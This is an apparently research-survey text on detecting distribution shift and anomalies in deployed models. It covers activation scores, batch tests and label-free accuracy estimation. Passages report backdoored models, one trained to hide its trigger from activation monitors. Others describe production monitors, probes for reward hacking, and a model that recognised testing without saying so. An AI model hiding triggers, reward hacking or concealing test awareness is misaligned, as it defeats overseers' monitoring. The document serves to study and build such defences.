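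A more direct attempt to compare mechanisms comes from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They use the loss against the model's own answer, but they look at how this loss changes when they slightly alter the model's weights. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, the same alterations should raise or lower both losses. The procedure is as follows:

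1. Record the model's answer to each trusted input and each new input.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model.
3. Compute the loss of every copy against the recorded answers.
4. For each new input, calculate the correlation between its losses and those of each trusted input.
5. Average the correlations, and treat a low average as anomalous.

For example, suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on three altered copies of the model. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a correlation of 1 with it, although its losses are twice as large. An input with losses of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 has a correlation of 0, which suggests that it depends on different parts of the model.

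The researchers compared this method with scores computed from activations, including a variational autoencoder. These are some of the AUROCs on Gemma 2 2B:

| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Autoencoder | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, early in backdoor training | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Fixed string, after more training | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| User's biography implies a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

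The last row is closest to the original aim, because a software engineer's biography is not a strange input. In that row, both activation scores were near chance, while loss correlation still worked. The autoencoder result is the most direct evidence here on reconstruction, but it comes from a single design with a 32-number code. Activation scores also did worse than loss correlation on a model trained to hide its trigger from them.

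Loss correlation was less effective at detecting images that were merely unfamiliar. With CIFAR-10 as the reference data and similar-looking images as the shifted data, its online version had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.906 for the nearest-neighbour score. A method that is better at separating mechanisms can therefore be worse at detecting new inputs.

Keenan and colleagues also tested the method on Alice and Bob, and it separated them perfectly. But they used only addition, where activation scores were already nearly perfect. They used one name for each character, kept difficulty the same in the trusted and test data, and scored the test prompts as a batch. The result does not show whether the method would work on population or sentiment, where the activation scores failed on Llama.

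The extra computation is a serious obstacle to continuous use. On a high-end GPU, loss correlation took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, loss correlation took 26 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation score on every input, with a low threshold, and using loss correlation only on the flagged inputs. That saves time, but the activation score may fail to flag an input like the software engineer's biography.

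## How do scores on single inputs become an alarm for a deployed model?

An operator can flag every input whose score exceeds a threshold, or test whether a batch of scores differs from the reference scores. Thresholds produce mostly false alarms when shifted inputs are rare. Batch tests can detect a shift too small to notice in any single input, but only if it affects enough of the traffic.

### Thresholds and base rates

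Suppose a model receives a million requests a day and the operator sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the reference scores. About 10,000 normal requests will score above it every day. If 100 requests are shifted and half of them score above it, only 50 of the roughly 10,050 flagged requests are shifted, or about 0.5%.

This detector would do well on a benchmark. If normal and shifted scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches half of the shifted inputs with a threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores has an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a random shifted input scores higher than a random normal one, so it does not depend on how rare shifted inputs are.

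A stricter threshold is of limited help. At the 99.99th percentile, the same detector would flag about 100 normal requests and 8 of the 100 shifted ones. About one flag in 13 would be correct, but the detector would miss the other 92 shifted requests.

Strict thresholds also need a lot of reference data. Among 10,000 held-out reference scores, only one lies above the 99.99th percentile. Even the 99th percentile is uncertain with 1,000 held-out scores, because it depends on the ten highest. The true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%, which is between 4,000 and 16,000 false alarms a day.

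A more careful check of the flagged requests helps more. Suppose it confirms 90% of the shifted requests and 1% of the normal ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. That leaves 45 shifted requests and 100 normal ones, so 31% of the remaining flags are correct.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe trained on labelled activations classifies the clear cases, and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. When 8% of requests went to the language model, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars were wide.

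### What pooling gains

Suppose a shift raises the average score by only 0.2 standard deviations. For bell-shaped scores of equal width, the difference between a random shifted score and a random reference score has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √2. With Φ(x) for the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x,

AUROC = Φ(0.2/√2) = Φ(0.141) = 0.556

A threshold on single inputs would be almost useless. The average of *n* independent scores, however, has a standard error of only 1/√n standard deviations. If the operator knows the reference mean well, a two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the batch average is more than 1.960 standard errors from it. To have a 90% chance of an alarm (90% power), the shifted mean has to lie another 1.282 standard errors beyond that limit. This gives

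0.2 · √n = 1.960 + 1.282 = 3.242

n = (3.242 / 0.2)² ≈ 263

At a million requests a day, 263 requests arrive in about 23 seconds. If the operator had to estimate the reference mean from a batch of the same size, each batch would need about 526 inputs. Halving the shift quadruples the number of inputs needed.

The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, but requests from the same user are not. If each user sends ten requests whose scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large. The test then needs about 1,450 requests instead of 263.

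Pooling does not help detect the 100 shifted requests in a million. In the earlier example, each shifted request scored 2.33 standard deviations higher on average, so they raise the day's mean by only 0.00023 standard deviations. Detecting that with 90% power would take about 194 days of traffic. Counting flags does not help either, because the shifted requests add only 50 flags a day, while the daily number of false alarms varies by about 100 by chance.

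With a very large batch, the test can detect shifts too small for the operator to care about. For example, with a million independent scores, it will usually detect a shift of 0.003 standard deviations. One remedy is to raise an alarm only when the shift is statistically significant and also meets a minimum size, such as 0.1 standard deviations.

### Comparing whole distributions

A test of the mean misses some shifts. For example, the average may not change if half of the new inputs have unusually low reconstruction errors and the other half have unusually high ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of new scores with that of reference scores. Its test statistic is the largest difference, over all values z, between the share of reference scores at or below z and the share of new scores at or below z.

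In the AUROC example, the reference inputs have scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the shifted inputs have scores of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. At z = 3, three of the five reference scores are at or below z but none of the shifted scores are, so the difference is 0.6, the largest for any z. Two batches of five from the same distribution would differ by at least this much about 36% of the time, so the test would not raise an alarm. Five inputs per batch are too few for the test to detect this shift, even though the AUROC is 0.84.

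The KS test handles one number per input. An operator who has a vector for each input can test each coordinate separately, but this can miss a shift in how the coordinates combine. Suppose half of the reference activations are at (2,2) and half at (−2,−2), while the new ones are split evenly between (2,−2) and (−2,2). Each coordinate is still 2 half the time and −2 half the time, so separate tests detect no change.

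A kernel test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the vectors as wholes. It uses a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart, like the one in kernel PCA:

MMD² = average similarity within reference data + average similarity within new data − 2 · average similarity between the two

If the similarity is exp(−‖a − b‖²/16), the average similarity is 0.568 within each group and 0.368 between them, so MMD² is 0.40. It would be zero if the distributions were the same. The software tests whether a value is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the inputs between the two groups many times and recomputing MMD² after each shuffle.

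The operator can also train a classifier to tell reference data from deployment data. The operator splits both sets in half, trains the classifier on one half of each, and measures its loss on the rest. This needs no hand labeling, because the operator knows which set each input came from. If the two distributions are the same and the sets are equally large, the classifier can do no better than assign each set a probability of 1/2, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A held-out loss clearly below 0.69 is evidence of a shift, whereas with a head loss the warning is usually a high value.

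A simple version of the test uses the classifier's accuracy. Random guessing would classify 113 or more of 200 held-out inputs correctly less than 5% of the time, so an accuracy of 56.5% is enough to raise an alarm. The classifier also ranks the new inputs by how confidently it assigns them to deployment, which gives the operator examples to read. But it may use any difference between the two sets of inputs, even a date in the prompt.

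### Autoencoder codes against classifier outputs

Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests in *Failing Loudly*, which set the pattern for later work on batches. They used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating and zooming images, making adversarial changes, or removing images of one class. They applied each shift at up to three strengths, to 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. Batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, but they ran the slow kernel test only on batches of up to 1,000. They repeated each test on five random splits, at a 5% significance level.

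Before testing, they reduced most images to 32 numbers, using PCA, random projections or an autoencoder's code. The classifier outputs were the ten class probabilities from a ResNet-18. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that the tests detected. The KS columns give the results of testing each number separately.

| Representation | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 | Kernel, 100 | Kernel, 1,000 |
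|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| PCA | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Random projection | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Autoencoder, trained | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Autoencoder, random weights | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Classifier probabilities | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Classifier probabilities with KS tests performed best at every batch size, but with the kernel test they did worse than either autoencoder. The autoencoder with random weights did better than the trained one in most columns, so training helped little.

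The classifier's advantage came from its probabilities. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the predicted class, the detection rate was 0.22 with 100 images and 0.57 with 10,000. A second classifier, trained to separate reference from deployment data, had a detection rate of 0.21 with 100 images and 0.67 with 10,000. It is at a disadvantage with small batches because it has to learn the difference from half of the data.

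Shifts that affected few images were hard to detect. With 100 images, KS tests on the classifier probabilities detected 64% of shifts when all images were affected but only 25% when a tenth were. Tests with 100 images missed the removal of images of one class 93% of the time, and tests with 10,000 images missed it 30% of the time.

The ranking says little about reconstruction error, which the study did not test. The autoencoders compressed pixels, and the tests used only their codes.

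Batch tests can be sensitive enough to flag harmless differences. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which most researchers treat as samples from one distribution. The 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The difference is barely visible, and they judged it harmless after checking the classifier's accuracy.

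### Windows and activation graphs

Later studies also tested batches of inputs but compared different quantities. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used only the entropy of an ImageNet classifier's predictions. From 49,000 reference images, they computed ten entropy thresholds, each with a lower limit on the share of normal images that should fall below it. Their detector takes a window of recent images, measures how far the share below each threshold falls short of its limit, and averages the shortfalls. If at least half of normal images should fall below a threshold and only 30% of the window does, the shortfall is 0.2.

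The experiments used windows of 10 to 1,000 images and shifts that included noise, rotation, zoom and unfamiliar objects. With a ResNet-50 and windows of 50 images, the method separated shifted windows from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.95. KS tests on the class probabilities reached 0.87, and a t-test that compared only the average entropy reached 0.74. With 1,000 images, the KS tests were nearly perfect, but the t-test reached only 0.90. The same score can therefore give a weak or a strong alarm, depending on whether the test compares its average or its whole distribution.

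The method counts only shortfalls, so a shift that makes the classifier more confident does not raise an alarm. Its p-values are also doubtful, because the calculation treats the ten results for each image as if they came from ten separate images. An operator could avoid the p-value problem by setting the alarm level on windows of held-out reference data.

The method was also designed to be fast. With a million reference inputs and a window of ten, it took 0.0005 seconds, while the KS tests took 95.3 seconds. Much of the difference comes from reprocessing the whole reference set for every window. Software that sorts the reference scores once in advance can compute the KS statistic by looking up only the new scores.

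Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, went back inside the network. They multiply each number entering a layer by each of its outgoing weights, which gives a matrix they call an activation graph. They then measure how far an input's matrix is from the average matrix of each class. Let h be the activation entering the layer, μ_c its mean for class *c*, and wᵢ the list of weights leaving the *i*-th number. The squared distance works out to

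distance_c² = Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖² · (hᵢ − μ_c,ᵢ)²

This is an ordinary distance from a class mean, except that it gives more weight to the numbers the layer uses most. With ten classes, each input has ten distances, and the researchers ran a separate KS test on the distances to each class mean.

Across several image sets and kinds of shift, these tests detected an average of 40.7% of shifts with 100 images, compared with 24.7% for the same tests on classifier probabilities. With 1,000 images, the averages were 80.4% and 59.2%. The gap was largest for blur. When the strongest blur affected half of a sample of 100 handwritten digits, tests on the distances detected it 92.4% of the time, compared with 5.3% for tests on the probabilities.

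The distances brought no improvement when only the class proportions changed. Arnal and colleagues had expected this, because the classifier's output already summarizes the network's information about the class. On pictures of clothing, distances from the last layer did slightly worse than probabilities (44.9% against 46.2%), but those from two layers earlier reached 53.7%, so the gain depended on the choice of layer.

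### Several layers and repeated checks

Every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. An operator who tests 32 layers at the 5% level would have an 81% chance of at least one false alarm if the layers were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each layer needs a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. Rabanser et al. and Arnal et al. both used this correction to combine their KS tests.

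Correcting for multiple tests raises the number of inputs needed to detect a move of 0.2 standard deviations in one layer's average with 90% power from 263 to about 494, a smaller increase than one might expect. The increase is larger when the operator tests every number in an activation. Arnal and colleagues blamed the correction when adding the class probabilities to their distances did not help.

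Each layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so the layers are far from independent and a Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. A permutation test can account for the correlation. It repeatedly shuffles whole inputs between the reference and new batches, computes the statistic for every layer, and records the largest value from each shuffle. The result is significant if the largest value from the unshuffled batches exceeds 95% of the recorded values.

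Repeating a test over time also makes false alarms more likely. Independent daily tests at the 5% level have about a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm within 30 days. Because a monitor has no fixed end date, the operator can't divide the 5% by the number of days. The operator can instead decide how often to tolerate a false alarm and set the level to match. For example, a daily test at a level of 1/365 gives about one false alarm a year.

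Separate daily tests can overlook a small shift that persists. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. Let z_t be the distance of day *t*'s average score from the reference mean, in units of the normal variation between days. Starting from zero, the monitor computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds 4. If every day's average is one unit too high, no single day looks significant, but the sum grows by 0.5 a day and passes 4 on the ninth day. On normal days, the −0.5 keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. If those days follow independent bell curves, a false alarm comes about once a year. Catching a fall in the score takes a second sum with the sign reversed.

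When a day's mean score is taken over a million requests, its standard error from random sampling is tiny, but the difference between a Tuesday and a Sunday may be much larger. The operator should therefore estimate normal variation from the daily averages of past normal days, ideally comparing each day with the same day of the week. The reference mean should also stay fixed, because a monitor that compares each day only with the day before can miss a drift of 0.02 standard deviations a day, which adds up to 0.2 in ten days.

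If an operator retests a growing collection of data after every input, a fixed 5% rule will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. Confidence sequences avoid this by giving wider limits that hold at all times at once. Rabanser and colleagues left detection in live streams as an open problem, partly because neighbouring inputs are closely related. Arnal and colleagues cite a later method by Jang and colleagues (2022) that sequentially tests a classifier that distinguishes reference data from deployment data.

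### When the software changes and the users do not

An activation depends on the network's weights and on the full text the network receives, so its score can change even when users ask the same things. A new version of the model changes every activation. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, adds a rounding error. If that error points in random directions, most of it falls outside the few directions that a PCA detector keeps, and the score rises for every input, including familiar ones.

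A prompt template is the fixed text that an application puts around a user's message. Later tokens in a transformer draw on earlier ones, so a new template can also change the activations for the user's own words. Scoring only those words therefore does not remove the template's effect.

An operator can separate these causes by rescoring a fixed control set at regular intervals. The operator should store the set both as complete token sequences, including the old template, and as bare user messages that pass through the current template.

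| Cause | Stored token sequences | Stored user messages | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights or quantisation | Scores move | Scores move | Scores move |
| New prompt template | No change | Scores move | Scores move |
| Different inputs from users | No change | No change | Scores move |

A control set of a few hundred stored inputs can reveal a slight change, because each input's new score is compared with its own earlier score, which cancels out differences in difficulty between inputs. If the software and the users change at the same time, subtracting the change in the control set's scores from the change in the live traffic's scores gives a rough estimate of how much came from the users. The estimate is rough because new weights may affect familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently.

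A shift toward longer conversations is a real change in the inputs, but often not one the operator wants an alarm for. Length alone can raise a prompt's highest token score and its average SAE error. Comparing live prompts with reference prompts of similar length removes most of this effect. If an alarm fires but the scores within each length band are stable, length alone caused it.

Kramár and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind's monitoring probes generalized poorly to long prompts when trained on short ones, and that a common probe design flagged too many long prompts. They redesigned how the probe combines tokens because training on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much for similar results. Their probes learn from labels, but an autoencoder fitted only on short prompts has the same gap in its reference data.

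After a software change, the operator should refit the detector and reset its threshold using the same reference inputs as before, because its alarms are unreliable until then. The operator needs the inputs themselves, since activations stored from the old model are no longer a valid reference.

Refitting after a change in users' inputs calls for more caution, because the detector will then treat the new inputs as normal. Someone should first read a sample and decide whether they should count as normal. A detector refitted every week on the latest traffic would gradually come to treat a slow shift as normal. Keeping a copy fitted on the original reference data guards against this.

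### Monitors in production

Most activation monitors that AI companies have described publicly are trained to recognize a particular problem. Google DeepMind used the findings on cyberattack probes to deploy monitors for users' requests in Gemini, its main language model. OpenAI's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline method as a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. The probes in Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) target models that exploit flaws in how their work is graded.

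According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, although its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team says monitors that inspect activations have become more urgent because the company's newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

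*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool at Anthropic. One language model describes an activation in text, and a second reconstructs the activation from that text. The pair is trained as an autoencoder, with a reward for accurate reconstruction. The researchers used the descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so. Reconstruction error could in principle serve as an anomaly score, but the audit relied on the content of the descriptions.

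None of these accounts describes an unfamiliarity score that raises alarms in production, though one may exist, since companies do not publish everything they run. The base-rate calculation suggests why companies might not choose such a score first. Most unfamiliar requests to a general chatbot are harmless, while a probe for cyberattacks at least responds to what its operator wants to stop. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), many monitoring techniques are new, and their effectiveness and limits remain poorly understood.

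Software for running such monitors has become easier to obtain. A language-model server processes tokens from many users in one pass, so a monitor has to match each activation to its request. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents a tool that does this for vLLM, a widely used server program, but operators have to supply their own trained probes. A monitor can run inline, where it can stop a reply, or separately, where it only observes. A batch test can run separately because it doesn't have to determine whether to stop individual replies.

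### Running costs

Activation monitors need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Barkley and colleagues tested ReSCOPED, their diffusion-based detector, on Qwen3-4B with an NVIDIA 4090, a consumer graphics card, and measured about 5.4 milliseconds of extra delay per prompt. The detector has about 8 million parameters and took two minutes to train. At that speed, one such card would score a million prompts in about an hour and a half.

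Scoring every token takes more computation. For one activation of Llama 3.1 8B, a PCA error with 100 directions takes about 0.8 million multiplications and a Mahalanobis distance about 17 million. The encoder of the SAE that Suresh and colleagues used takes about 268 million, roughly 3% of the 8 billion the model performs per token. Running an encoder of that size at each of the 32 layers would therefore take about as much computation as running the model.

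The best measurement of a token-by-token monitor on a large model comes from a probe trained with labels. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) attached a probe with about 350,000 parameters to Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by 0.6%, but it ran on an extra GPU.

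Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a separate language-model monitor. Using both together cost about a fiftieth as much as running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every request.

A batch alarm can use even less compute, because it does not need to score every request. If the prompts are independent, a random sample of 5,000 a day is enough to detect a shift in the mean score of about 0.05 standard deviations with 90% power. Scoring that sample with ReSCOPED would take 27 seconds.

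## Does an alarm mean that the model's answers have got worse?

Not necessarily. An alarm indicates that inputs or activations differ from the reference data, but a model can answer unfamiliar inputs correctly and familiar ones wrongly. For a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Predictions mostly right | Predictions often wrong |
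|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | The same kinds of patients, with the same treatments | The same kinds of patients, but a new drug now saves many whom the model expects to die |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Records from later years | Patients from age groups missing from the training data |

The examples in the bottom row come from real hospital records. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell. They trained another model on adults aged 18 to 52, and its performance fell clearly as they added patients of other ages to the test data.

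The new drug changes the relation between inputs and correct answers, and label-free scores cannot detect this change if the inputs stay the same. An alarm about the later records, by contrast, could lead to unnecessary retraining. Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors test only whether an input leads to unusual activations or an unconfident prediction, and the model's answer can be right in either case.

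### When a label-free loss equals the real one

Entropy equals the expected real loss if the head's probabilities are correct, but a shift can make them wrong. Let p_k be the head's probability for class *k*, and q_k the share of such inputs for which *k* is actually the right answer. Then

expected real loss = −Σ_k q_k log p_k

Entropy is the same sum with p_k in place of q_k. Suppose a head with two classes gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9 on every input. On the reference data it is right 90% of the time, so both quantities are 0.33. After a shift the head still gives 0.9, but it is right only 60% of the time:

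expected real loss = −0.6 log 0.9 − 0.4 log 0.1 = 0.98

entropy = −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.33

The real loss has tripled, but the entropy hasn't changed, so a monitor based on entropy raises no alarm.

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the logits by a constant T before the softmax. Here T = 5.4 would lower the head's confidence to 0.6 and make both quantities 0.67. Finding that value requires labels from after the shift, but the operator normally chooses T on labelled reference data, where the head's confidence was already correct and the best T is 1.

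### Predicting the model's mistakes

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, trained a second model to estimate the first one's errors. The version that worked best amounts to the following steps:

1. Measure the deployed model's error on labelled inputs, and train an error estimator to predict it from the input.
2. On other labelled inputs, choose what counts as a high error and a cut-off for the estimates. At most about 20% of the inputs above the cut-off should have a low real error, and the cut-off should catch as many high errors as possible.
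3. Record the share of these labelled inputs above the cut-off.
4. In deployment, estimate the error on each new input and keep a running share of those above the cut-off.
5. Raise an alarm when the running share exceeds the recorded share by more than a chosen tolerance and a margin for chance.

The margin comes from a confidence sequence, so the operator can check after every input. For example, if the recorded share is 10% and the tolerance and margin add up to 3 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the running share passes 13%.

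Steps 4 and 5 are an ordinary shift test on a single score. They test for harm only if a high estimate still means a likely error after the shift. In particular, inputs that the estimator flags but the model handles well must not become more common. Amoukou and colleagues found that this condition held in about half of their tests. In the other half, the share of such inputs often rose by less than one percentage point.

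The method can work even when the estimator is inaccurate. In tests with simulated shifts on four sets of tabular data, the estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors, but the method still caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead of counting high ones caught 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false.

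Real shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained income classifiers on US census data from 2014, one for each state, and tested them on other states and years. The method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm was therefore good evidence of harm, but the lack of one was weak evidence that the model was still accurate.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

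An operator may want an estimate of the model's accuracy instead of a yes-or-no alarm. The average confidence is a poor estimate, as the example of the overconfident head shows. Average thresholded confidence uses labelled reference data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of reference inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on them. If the model is 90% accurate on the reference data and 90% of those inputs have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 75% of new inputs exceed it, the estimated accuracy on the new inputs is 75%.

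This requires the share of low-confidence inputs to keep matching the share of errors, though a confidence of 0.7 needn't mean a 70% chance of being right. It would still fail on the overconfident head, because that head's confidence never changes.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues used a separate threshold for each predicted class. Models trained mostly on common classes tend to be overconfident about those classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single threshold doesn't suit both. Across 197 shifts in everyday photographs and pictures of skin lesions, separate thresholds reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Averaging several estimation methods reduced it to 3.1.

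Other measures were much harder to estimate. The combined method's estimates of precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct, were off by an average of 24 points. Accuracy estimates were also poor when the mix of classes changed greatly. When the new data contained only the two rarest classes, the class-specific methods' estimates were off by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 27.0 for the ordinary versions.

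### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

When two models disagree about an input, at least one of them is wrong. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that if two networks of the same design train on the same data from different random starting points, the share of familiar inputs on which they agree roughly equals their accuracy.

Under a shift, researchers use several models and a pattern called agreement-on-the-line. Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative probability. For many shifts, a straight line relates accuracy on reference data to accuracy on new data:

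Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + b

Agreement between pairs of models often follows a line with the same a and b, and it can be measured without labels. The operator can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its known reference accuracy. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on the reference data should have about 78% on the new data.

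The models have to make different mistakes, because models that share a mistake agree while being wrong. This is a problem for models fine-tuned from the same base. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making such models differ: starting the head from random weights, reordering the training data, and training on different subsets of the data. Only random heads reliably gave matching lines. For GPT-2 and a similar small model answering questions about Reddit posts, the estimates had an average relative error of 3.5% with random heads and 9.6% with reordered data.

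Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten estimation methods on 29 shifted datasets in *ODP-Bench*. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between each method's estimates for many models and the models' real accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the method ranks the models perfectly, and a negative correlation means that models with better estimates tend to be less accurate.

| Shifted data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
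|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.951 | 0.991 |
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 0.296 | −0.637 |
| Water birds photographed on land | 0.219 | 0.473 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.052 | −0.530 |

Thresholded confidence exceeded 0.7 on 19 of the 29 datasets and agreement did so on 20, but both failed on the three datasets that isolated a group on which models do badly. Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to misleading associations in the training data. For example, a model that has seen mostly blond women and dark-haired men may confidently classify a blond man as not blond. His hair and face are each familiar to the model, and its confidence doesn't reveal the mistake.

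The benchmark compares different models on the same data, whereas an operator usually follows one model over time, so a high correlation does not guarantee that the estimated percentage is accurate. It is also unclear which method is best. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) found the nuclear norm, which combines confidence with how widely predictions spread across classes, to be the most robust and accurate measure, but in ODP-Bench its correlation exceeded 0.7 on only seven datasets.

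### Disagreement as an alarm

Detectron, a test that Ginsberg and colleagues published in 2023, trains a critic to agree with the deployed model on the training data but disagree with it on the new data. The test flags a harmful shift if the critic disagrees significantly more than it would on reference data (*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, 2025). The idea is that if the training data don't determine the answers to new inputs, the deployed model may get them wrong.

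Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, avoids training a critic for every batch. Its classifier head learns a probability distribution over the logits instead of a single set of logits. D3M uses this distribution to draw many alternative sets of predictions for a batch, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main predictions. It raises an alarm if this rate is high compared with the rates for batches of reference data.

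The researchers tested the detectors on three shifts known to reduce accuracy, so here every alarm was correct. With batches of 50 inputs and a 10% false-alarm level, these were the shares of batches detected:

| Detector | Heart patients at other hospitals | Newly collected CIFAR-10 images | Tissue slides from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
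| Detectron | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

The new CIFAR-10 images look much like the old ones. The activation distance flagged batches of them no more often than chance, while the disagreement methods flagged most of the batches. D3M's results for heart patients varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

Disagreement can also cause false alarms, because a critic can contradict the deployed model wherever there are no training data, even if the model is right. On health-survey data, Amoukou and colleagues found that Detectron caught 98% of harmful shifts but that 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method caught 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false. Detectron also flagged most batches of 100 unshifted inputs. A well-calibrated test should rarely do that, so the set-up may have put Detectron at a disadvantage.

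### Explanation shift

Some shifts are harmless because the model ignores the part of the input that changed. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, therefore compare explanations of predictions instead of inputs. They use Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input's features. In a linear model with independent features, feature *i* contributes

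aᵢ · (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where aᵢ is its weight and μᵢ its mean. A feature with zero weight always contributes zero, so a change in it raises no alarm. The detector is a classifier that tries to tell explanations for new data from explanations for reference data. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the model uses its inputs as before.

The method can also reveal shifts that tests on separate features miss. In one simulation, two features kept their individual distributions but became correlated. Tests on each feature found no shift in 50,000 samples, while tests on the Shapley values found a very clear one.

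A model's explanations can change without its answers getting worse. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂ and the model has learned this rule. If x₁ at first lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and the two ranges then swap, the explanations change but every prediction is still right. Mougan and colleagues say that a model's decline cannot in general be predicted without labels, and that their method does not change this.

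### Typos and wrong answers in Llama

A model can be less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. In the exam-question test by Suresh and colleagues, typos in 5% of the words cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.7% to 51.0% and increased the number of active SAE features.

Accuracy need not fall in proportion to the anomaly score. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model whose activations the researchers couldn't inspect, fell from 82.1% accuracy to 74.9% at a typo rate of 5%, and to 68.8% at a rate of 75%. More than half of the loss had occurred by the 5% rate. A score that rose steadily with the typo rate would have been a poor measure of the lost accuracy.

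The Llama figures are averages for each typo rate, so they do not show that the count can identify wrong answers. If typos added 20 active features to every question and made the model miss an extra 16 questions in 100 at random, the average count and the error rate would rise together. At any one typo rate, though, the count would not help find the wrong answers. A direct test would hold the typo rate and question length fixed and compute the count's AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones. The averages also do not show whether the extra features contribute to the mistakes or the typos cause both.

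### What an estimate without labels has to assume

If every correct label were reversed and the inputs stayed the same, a label-free estimate of accuracy would not change. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states more generally that without assumptions about the shift, nobody can meaningfully predict the new labels or their distribution.

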